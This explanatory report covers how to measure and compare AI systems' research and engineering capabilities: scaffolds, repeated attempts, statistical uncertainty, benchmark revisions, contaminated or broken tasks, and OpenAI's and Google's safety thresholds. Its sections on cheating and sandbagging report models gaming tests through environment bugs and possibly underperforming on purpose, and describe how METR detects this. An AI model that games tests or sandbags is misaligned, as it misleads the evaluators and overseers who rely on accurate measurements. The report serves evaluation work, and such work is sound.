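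Real systems gain much less from repeated attempts than the formula predicts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If the attempts had been independent and the competitions equally hard, eight attempts would have raised its score to 77%. In the extreme case, a system that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others scores 20% however often it tries. Readers therefore can't use the formula to convert a best-of-eight score into a single-attempt score.

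Evaluators can estimate the figure from a larger pool of runs. If *c* of *n* runs on a task succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* runs, called pass@*k*, is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For example, suppose one of four runs wins a medal. Three of the six possible pairs of runs include the winning one, so pass@2 is 50%. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts, almost exactly what o1-preview scored with one. A table that left out the number of attempts would show them as equals.

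A best-of-eight score is most useful to someone who can tell which attempt is best. For the training script in the earlier example, timing the eight versions shows which is fastest. On MLE-bench, the evaluators graded every run against test answers that a competitor would not have had, so a user who ran the agent eight times and had to pick one submission might score below 34.1%. For other purposes, the useful figure is how often *every* attempt succeeds. A system that works 80% of the time succeeds on all eight independent runs only 17% of the time.

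### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

There are two fair ways to compare models that need scaffolds. The first is to give every model the same scaffold, tools and budget. This suits a research group that already has a scaffold and wants to know which model to put in it.

HAL began by running different models with the same scaffold, because few such results existed. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of HAL's nine benchmarks had ever been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the nine models they planned to compare. They ran the models on the benchmarks in 21,730 attempts, which cost about $40,000, and published all the logs.

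Testing every model with the same scaffold may favour some models over others. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. HAL's designers had assumed that models and scaffolds were largely independent. After Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench jumped, they began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models.

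The other fair comparison lets each model use the scaffold that suits it best, with the same total cost for each system. It measures how much work each model can do for the same money, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. This also matters to anyone assessing how close AI is to automating research, since a company that automates its research will use the best scaffold it has.

Results on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, suggest that the choice of scaffold can change which model leads. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.5% for GPT-5.4 with a common scaffold that offers only a command line. In the model developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads 57.7% to 53.4%. CAIS had also corrected faults in the benchmark, so the scaffold isn't the only difference.

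CAIS's own runs with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, are a cleaner test. Switching from the common scaffold to Codex raised GPT-5.4's score by about 4 points and that of the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano by almost 15, from 37.4% to 52.1%. GPT-5.4 nano in Codex scored higher than GPT-5.4 in the common scaffold.

None of these figures is adjusted for cost, although doing so can change which system comes out ahead. Suppose System X solves 50% of its tasks at $2 per attempt, and System Y solves 70% at $10. For $10 a task, X gets five attempts. If the attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct solution, X solves 97% of the tasks. Without a way to tell which solution is correct, X still solves only 50%, and Y is the better choice.

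HAL publishes cost beside accuracy and marks each system whose accuracy no other system, or mixture of systems, beats at the same cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The most expensive model was marked on only one of the nine benchmarks.

Evaluators must choose a scaffold using different tasks from those they score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks with any of three scaffolds. An evaluator who tries all three and reports only the highest score will report about 59% on average. MLE-bench has seven extra competitions for developing scaffolds, so that nobody has to tune on the 75 that are scored. Even with separate tasks, a developer will probably tune more carefully for its own model than for a competitor's, so a report should say who did the tuning and for how long.

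AstaBench publishes results for both common and specialised scaffolds, so readers can compare models under the same scaffold or compare complete systems. Ai2's own research agent, Asta v0, had the best overall score at 53.0%, followed by GPT-5 in a ReAct scaffold at 44.0%. The leaderboard labels Asta v0's tools as fully custom, so some of its nine-point lead may come from the tools.

The results also show that testing a new model in only one scaffold can be misleading. On SUPER-Expert, where agents set up and run machine learning experiments from research code, replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised the ReAct system's score by 24.8 points to 41%. In Smolagents Coder, a more custom-built scaffold, GPT-5 lowered performance on coding and experiments. Bragg and colleagues think OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work. A laboratory using a different scaffold could have made its system worse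 by upgrading because of the ReAct result. These scores are from 2025, and Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports newer results that include GPT-5.5.

### Whether a difference could be luck

Suppose two systems have matching setups and each attempts the same 20 tasks once. The first solves 12 and the second solves 9, so their scores are 0.60 and 0.45. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

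√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) = 0.16

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.16 to 0.46, about two standard errors on each side of the observed 0.15, so the second system could easily be the better one.

This calculation treats the scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of tasks. Since both systems attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set:

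| | Second system solved it | Second system failed |
|---|---|---|
| First system solved it | 8 tasks | 4 tasks |
| First system failed | 1 task | 7 tasks |

Each task now counts as +1 if only the first system solved it, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.15, but the standard error falls to

√((5/20 − 0.15²) / 20) = 0.11

The interval narrows to between −0.06 and 0.36 but still includes zero, so the evaluator can't conclude that the first system is better. Counting the five tasks on which the systems differ leads to the same conclusion. If the systems were equally likely to win each one, a split of four to one or wider would happen 37.5% of the time.

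If the same pattern continued on more tasks, the paired interval would exclude zero with 39 or more tasks, while the unpaired interval would do so only with 84 or more. Pairing therefore narrows the interval more than doubling the number of tasks would, and it requires only that results be published for each task. It helps most when the systems tend to solve the same tasks.

Repeating the tasks is also useful, but running 20 tasks five times is not equivalent to running 100 different tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.60 because it solves the same 12 tasks every time. The repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks, so the standard error of its score stays at 0.11. An evaluator who treated the 100 results as independent would report a standard error of 0.05.

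Evaluators can free up compute for repeated runs by dropping tasks that nearly every system solves or fails, since these rarely separate two systems. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only tasks with a 30% to 70% success rate in earlier attempts. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and preserved most of the ranking, even for systems with a new scaffold. The reduced set predicts a system's score on the full benchmark much less reliably, so it is better for ranking systems than for checking whether a system's score meets a threshold.

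### What error bars leave out

On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially led o1 by 7.8 points, or nine standard errors, but changing the scaffold reversed the lead. The standard errors were small because repeated runs in the same setup gave similar scores. They didn't include uncertainty about the choice of scaffold.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured that uncertainty using HAL's results. It defines reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine benchmarks for rankings of systems, with the scaffold fixed, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

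Their formula for models shows why a longer test often doesn't help:

*V*_model / (*V*_model + *V*_task / *t* + *V*_scaffold / *s* + *V*_rest / (*t* × *s*))

Here *t* is the number of tasks and *s* is the number of scaffolds. *V*_model measures how much the models truly differ. *V*_task and *V*_scaffold measure how much a model's advantage over the others varies across tasks and across scaffolds, respectively, and *V*_rest is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except *V*_scaffold / *s*. The next table uses invented values of 1, 2, 1 and 4 for the four variances, in the order of the formula.

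| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.71 |

With 80 runs either way, testing on four scaffolds gives a much more reliable ranking than testing on one scaffold with four times as many tasks. In the real data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

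Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds agree. Agreement was lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.15, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85. The CORE-Bench Hard figure covers 34 models, including some much weaker ones that do badly in any scaffold, so it can be high despite the reversal among the four Claude models. Two scaffolds can produce similar rankings overall but different rankings of the few leading models that a buyer is choosing between. The estimates are also rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58.

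Absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A safety policy that uses a fixed score as a threshold therefore has to fix the scaffold and budget too. Otherwise, a developer could cross the threshold or stay below it by changing the setup.

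## Comparing results across test versions and scoring rules

Even with the same scaffold and budget, two scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable, because developers add tasks, repair faulty ones, correct the grading and revise the human reference without renaming the benchmark. For example, METR's 50% time horizon for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 289 minutes in late 2025, 320 minutes in January 2026 and about 294 minutes in October 2026.

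### How METR's time horizons changed

The first figure, 4 hours 49 minutes, comes from METR's original suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to deal with tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Forty of the updates changed the task itself and 26 changed the estimate of how long a person needs (13 did both). If all 53 updated tasks came from the original suite, 102 of the 228 tasks (45%) are identical in both versions.

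METR also replaced the software that runs the agents. To check how much this mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes, then rose to 320 with the new software and the new tasks. The overall rise of 11% therefore combines a fall of about 7% and a rise of about 19%, though part of each change is due to chance.

The new version had very different effects on different models:

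| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Progress looks faster on the new suite because older models' estimated time horizons fell and newer models' rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one, so the estimated annual growth in horizons is 6.9-fold instead of 4.6-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

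Mixing the versions can produce a result that neither supports. Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times on the new one, but dividing Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite by GPT-5's on the original gives 2.3.

The next change, in March 2026, was to METR's fitting program rather than the tasks. The program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve of success rate against task length too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, for strong systems and shortened it for weak ones. For example, if a strong system succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length, its horizon is 9.9 hours. With a shallower slope of 0.5, the horizon is 13.7 hours. For a weak system that succeeds on only 20% of half-hour tasks, the same change in slope shortens the horizon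 from 6 minutes to 4.4. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained later that month.

By October, METR's data file listed Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is almost exactly the original figure, but only because the increase from the new tasks and the decrease from the new fit nearly cancelled out.

Other reasonable choices would also change the figures. In METR's analysis, counting Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might cut the leading models'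 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Correcting for failed human attempts would instead raise time horizons. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if many people gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that this correction raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, as long as the tasks stay the same.

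### How to count runs with cheating

Scores can also change because evaluators treat cheating differently. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

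| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. The other two rules would put it far above the range METR's suite can measure reliably.

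Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 30 involve cheating. Its score is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 57% (40 of 70) if evaluators discard them, and 70% if they count as successes. The agent might have succeeded honestly in some of the attempts where it cheated, so 40% is a lower limit on its ability and 70% is an upper limit.

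Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated is a neutral compromise only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot solve. An agent probably cheats more when it is stuck, so discarding those runs would remove mostly hard tasks and overstate its capability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

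Someone who wants to use the system should count cheating as failure, because a trick that passes the test doesn't give them working code. A safety assessment needs both the lower and upper limits of the estimate, since a model that cheats may still be capable of the task. METR narrowed the range using benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D tasks.

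The figures also depend on how much cheating the evaluators catch. If they miss 10 of the 30 cases in the example, the strict score rises from 40% to 50%. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A better detector would lower some scores even if the systems and tasks stayed the same, so changing the detector should count as creating a new test version.

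A new rule on cheating would not lower all scores equally. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan reported cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Those rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios and may be very different on research tasks. But if they vary even half as much there, the rule could easily reorder a leaderboard.

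The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Older systems need to run the repaired tasks too, because some of their scores may have come from the same loophole. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified still has many faults, even after a careful review. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed problems they found faulty. Three engineers reviewed each problem.

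In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 problems could also contain faults, but o3 usually solved them.

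If the 82 problems are impossible and the rest are sound, a perfect engineer would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Progress appeared to slow, possibly because models were approaching the highest score the benchmark allowed.

The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one problem's hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

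A model that remembers the original fix from its training data can still pass. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data, is therefore especially misleading on a benchmark with broken tasks, because remembering the answer helps most on tasks that skill alone can't solve.

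OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Repairing the benchmark could therefore produce different test versions, depending on which review is followed.

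Faults in SWE-Bench Pro can also either lower or raise a score. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered the answers or benefited from weak tests. Correcting such a score requires repairing the tasks and grading them again, not adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

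### Keeping answers out of training data

Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against leaks. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, so METR could check for leaks by recalculating its results without the public ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR suspects that this difference comes from Opus 4.6's particular skill at optimisation, although it looks like the effect of contamination. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that require optimisation, where Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

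All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public, so the private-only figure leaves out the tasks closest to AI research. Comparing it with the full-suite figure therefore can't show whether a model does better on the public tasks because they leaked or because it is good at that kind of work. To distinguish the two, METR would need private tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

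Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's engineers were able to examine SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public. If a task description in a private benchmark omits a necessary function name, outsiders may never find out. A second team could audit the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and the owner could publish them when it retires the benchmark. Even private tasks have to pass through the servers of whoever runs the model, so METR looks for providers of open models that don't retain data.

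Dated tasks are an alternative that outsiders can inspect. Evaluators write or collect them after a model's training data ends, so the answers cannot have been in that data. The protection is temporary, as Epoch AI found with InnovationEval, and it depends on knowing exactly when each model's training data ends. Evaluators also need a new batch for each generation of models, and the batches may not be equally hard.

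For tasks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and "canary strings", unique pieces of text that developers can search for when they filter training data. Canary strings work only if every developer filters for them, and filtering misses copies of the answer posted without the string.

### Linking two versions

Suppose an evaluator has these scores from two versions of a benchmark:

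| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | Not tested |
| C | Not tested | 39 |

Version 2 seems to be harder, since A scored 10 points lower on it, a drop of a quarter. If every system would lose 10 points, B would score 40 on version 2 and beat C. If every system would instead lose a quarter of its score, B would score 37.5 and lose to C. A's two scores fit both assumptions, so only running B on version 2 can show whether it beats C.

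More linking systems would help, but METR's revision shows how far off a conversion could still be. Opus 4.5's horizon rose 11% on the new suite. Applying the same rise to GPT-5 would have given it a horizon of 153 minutes, but the measured value was 214 minutes.

How much evaluators have to redo for older systems depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What to do for older systems | Example |
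|---|---|---|
| Tasks added | Run the new tasks | METR's 73 additions |
| Tasks reworded or repaired | Rerun those tasks | 40 METR tasks |
| Tasks removed | Recalculate the score without them | METR's 15 removals |
| Grading corrected | Regrade the saved answers | The CORE-Bench correction |
| Human times revised | Fit the curve again | 26 METR tasks |
| Fitting method changed | Fit the curve again | METR's fix of March 2026 |
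| Software for running agents replaced | Rerun everything, or test the effect on a sample | METR's five-model check |
| Answers leaked | Replace the leaked tasks, then run the new ones | SWE-bench Verified |

Several of these steps take little work if evaluators have kept each agent's answers and its result on every task. If the agent could see its score during the run, however, evaluators have to rerun it instead of regrading its saved answers, because a different grader might have led it to act differently.

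If the developer has withdrawn the older system, B, the evaluator can still compare B and C on the tasks that are identical in both versions, as long as the grading and setup are the same too. This comparison uses less data and measures performance only on the shared tasks. It may also favour C, because C's developer has had more time to train on those tasks, deliberately or not.

Evaluators should then keep the two versions as separate series, each with its own name and dates. METR's page shows results from both suites and logs changes by date, including the fix of March 2026. Without the log, a reader comparing a chart from February with one from April could mistake the effect of the fix for a decline in the models' performance.

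METR publishes one joined trend, labeled as such, which uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new ones for later models. Its doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, the same as on the original suite. Joining the series did little harm because horizons grew so much over those years that a 50% shift at one end hardly changes the slope. But a shift of that size could account for the entire result when comparing two recent models or claiming that progress has sped up in the past year, so evaluators should never join the series in those cases.

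### What to do when a test is saturated

When the leading systems' scores stop rising, the first step is to examine the remaining failures. If most of them come from broken tasks, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the test can no longer distinguish between those systems, even if their scores are well below 100%.

When a result exceeds what a test can measure reliably, evaluators should report a lower bound until a better test is ready. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, so an estimate of 40 hours is best reported as "over 16 hours", and two systems above that limit should count as tied. A perfect score also gives only a lower bound. If a system passes 20 out of 20 independent tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would pass at least 86% of similar tasks.

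Adding a few harder tasks may not help for long. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated again in its progress report for the following month. Evidence about these long tasks is also limited, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

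Once a test no longer separates the systems that matter, its owner should stop using it for headline comparisons and introduce a replacement, with an overlap period in which evaluators run the same systems on both tests. They should include weak, middling and strong systems, since METR's revision affected old and new models in opposite directions. They should also start early, before older models are withdrawn. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its original suite, partly because some were no longer available. It had run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn.

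Evaluators need to audit the replacement before relying on it, or they may have to switch again within months, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's results therefore need the same overlap with Time Horizon 1.1 before the two can be read as a single trend.

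## Reporting the separate measures and deciding from them

Readers can't tell whether two scores come from the same test version or the same budget unless the evaluators report both. Nine items cover most of what a reader needs. The table shows them for an invented result in which a system called G replicates machine learning papers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model G, version of 3 September 2026, high reasoning effort, in the evaluators' own scaffold |
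| Date of the runs | 12 to 19 October 2026 |
| Test version | Ten-paper edition, grading code of March 2026 |
| Setup | 36 hours per paper, one H100 GPU, web access without the authors' code, safety filters on |
| Attempts | Three per paper; the score is the average |
| Score and uncertainty | 41%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 49% |
| Human reference | Best of three doctoral students after 48 hours: 44%, on four of the papers |
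| Who ran it | An outside group; the developer supplied free tokens |
| Known faults | One paper's data is offline; the AI grader is lenient about code that doesn't run |

If a result is missing, the report should give the reason in its place. The evaluators may have run out of money, a safety filter may have blocked the run, or the developer may have withheld a poor score, and readers can't tell which from a blank cell.

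### A complete profile

Here is a full profile for G and a rival, F, both invented. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | F | G | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: median speed-up on ten training scripts | 6× | 4× | F's speed-up is 1.5 times G's (1.2 to 1.9) |
| Engineering: share of 200 coding tasks solved | 62% | 59% | F leads by 3 points (−3 to 9) |
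| Replication: rubric score on ten papers | 34% in 12 hours | 41% in 36 hours | Not comparable, because the budgets differ |
| Open-ended research: papers that experts would accept | 0 of 4 | Not tested (no money left) | No comparison |
| Real work: share of 120 past requests completed correctly | 40% | 55% | G leads by 15 points (5 to 25) |

G's higher replication score may come entirely from its longer runs. Running F for 36 hours as well would remove this mismatch. Grading a copy of G's work saved after 12 hours would take less compute, but it would be less fair to G, whose work may have been paced for the longer run. If F had scored higher in 12 hours than G did in 36, the result would have favoured F despite the mismatch, provided that extra time doesn't lower F's score.

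Under a cautious rule for comparing profiles, one system is better overall only if it is at least as good on every comparable measure and better on at least one. Because scores are noisy, evaluators have to decide beforehand how large a shortfall to ignore. If they choose 5 points, F counts as at least as good as G on engineering, because the interval rules out a shortfall of more than 3 points. G doesn't count as at least as good as F, because it could be 9 points behind.

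Neither F nor G is better overall. The report should state that F produces faster training code, G completes more of the real requests researchers make, and nobody yet knows how they compare on replication or open-ended research.

The rule is easier to satisfy when results are missing. If F's developer had withheld the real-work score, F would have won on the two remaining comparable measures. Anyone who claims that a system is "better overall" should therefore state how many measures the claim covers and which ones it leaves out.

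### Adding a summary figure

The rule will often fail to produce a winner, and someone still has to choose. A summary figure can help if it comes with its purpose, its weights and a range.

Suppose a team spends $12,000 a month running training scripts and gives its agent 100 requests a month. It values a completed request at $100. F cuts the computing bill by five sixths and G by three quarters. The entry below the profile would then read:

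| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose an agent for this team |
| Weights | $12,000 computing bill; $100 per completed request |
| Monthly saving | F: $14,000. G: $14,500 |
| If a request is worth $50 to $150 | Between F ahead by $250 and G ahead by $1,250 |
| If G's real-work lead is 5 to 25 points | Between F ahead by $500 and G ahead by $1,500 |
| Left out | Engineering, which overlaps with real work; replication and open-ended research |

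Both ranges include results where F is better and results where G is better, so the $500 gap isn't a good reason to choose G. The team could reasonably decide on price, or check how much a completed request is worth, since F is better if a request is worth less than about $67.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google

A safety decision depends less on which system is ahead than on whether a system has reached a stated level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (edition of 15 April 2025) sets two levels for "AI self-improvement", High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two for machine learning R&D, acceleration level 1 and automation level 1. Google published this edition, version 3.1, in April, and it was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

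| Threshold | Definition, closely paraphrased | Evidence that a model has reached it | Evidence that it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline | Teams with the model do as well as teams with such an engineer and 2024 tools | They do clearly worse |
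| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Repeated wins over leading researchers on open-ended questions | Many failures on such questions, despite serious efforts to help the agent succeed |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generational improvement, such as o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | Dated scores of successive models on a fixed measure | The same scores, rising more slowly |
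| Google, acceleration level 1 | The model has been used to accelerate AI development, and AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates as a result | A faster trend, plus evidence that AI caused it | An unchanged trend, or a different cause |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | AI does a team's whole workload, with full cost records | AI can't do an essential part of the work, or costs far more |

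The consequences differ greatly. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at High, while at Critical it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Google recommends its security level 3 for acceleration and the stricter level 4 for automation. It also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before external or high-risk internal use.

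OpenAI has published survey evidence directly relevant to the High threshold. In its November survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, Infobae reported. On other questions, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents for three months, according to OpenAI.

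Those answers suggest that the model's help has reached or passed the High level, at least for the people surveyed. But they are about hypothetical choices, and 28 people may not represent all researchers. Better evidence would come from a randomised trial in which half of a set of comparable projects got the new model and the other half got an engineer and a 2024 model. Chan and colleagues warn that randomised comparisons take much more effort than benchmarks or surveys.

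The lagging indicator for Critical can only confirm the danger late. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement in four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before the indicator was met. Any earlier warning has to come from the leading indicator, which OpenAI doesn't define further. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, reasonably argues that OpenAI needs to explain what would make a research scientist superhuman, since AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

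Google's acceleration level depends on what has already happened, so a newly trained model that nobody has used can't have reached it, however capable it is. Google also doesn't put a number on "substantially", whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. The automation level is about what a model *can* do, so capability tests are more useful for it, but "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Under the first reading, it would be enough to fully automate the work of the team whose work is easiest to automate, while the second would also require automating the hardest team's work.

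### Ruling a capability in or out

There may be more than one route to a dangerous capability. AI agents could greatly accelerate research by developing good judgement and running whole projects, or they might do it with poor judgement, by trying thousands of ideas on problems where a program can score the results. A convincing demonstration of either route is enough to show that the capability exists. To rule it out, evaluators need strong evidence that both routes fail, and the papers rejected in shadow evaluations are evidence about only the first.

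F's four failures on open-ended questions aren't strong evidence even for that route. A system that succeeds on half of such questions would fail all four about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%, evaluators would need 29 straight failures on independent questions.

Some thresholds require AI to succeed at every part of a job. Evaluators can rule out full automation of a particular team, for example, by finding one essential task that AI can't do at a reasonable cost, but to confirm it they must show that AI can do all the essential tasks. Other thresholds can be reached through any one of several abilities, so evaluators must rule out each ability to show that AI falls short. They should therefore work out first whether the abilities they test are alternative routes to the threshold or are all necessary for it.

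Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the best performance out of a model, mainly undermines attempts to rule a capability out. If a company had set a trigger of 20% on PaperBench, o1 would have seemed safely below it with the basic scaffold (13.2%) but above it with the iterative one (24.4%). A failure may therefore only reflect a poor scaffold. Even with a poor scaffold, a success still shows that the model has the capability, but evaluators have to check that it didn't come from cheating or leaked answers.

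Google argues that elicitation is less of a problem for AI R&D than for other risks. It doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine learning R&D than Google does, so its own progress can serve as evidence alongside tests. This argument is reasonable for a model that Google's researchers have used for months, but much weaker for one they received last week, because they may not have found the best ways to use it.

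A model might also deliberately underperform, or sandbag. OpenAI lists two responses, finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound on what the model could score. For GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance and sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR judge that sandbagging was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which may make such checks harder.

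If the evidence is too weak to show whether a model has a capability, evaluators should report that they can't rule it out. OpenAI did this in August 2026 for the Critical level in cybersecurity, based on test results and expert assessments. A weak case for low risk also doesn't prove that the risk is high. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

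### Choosing the flattering measure

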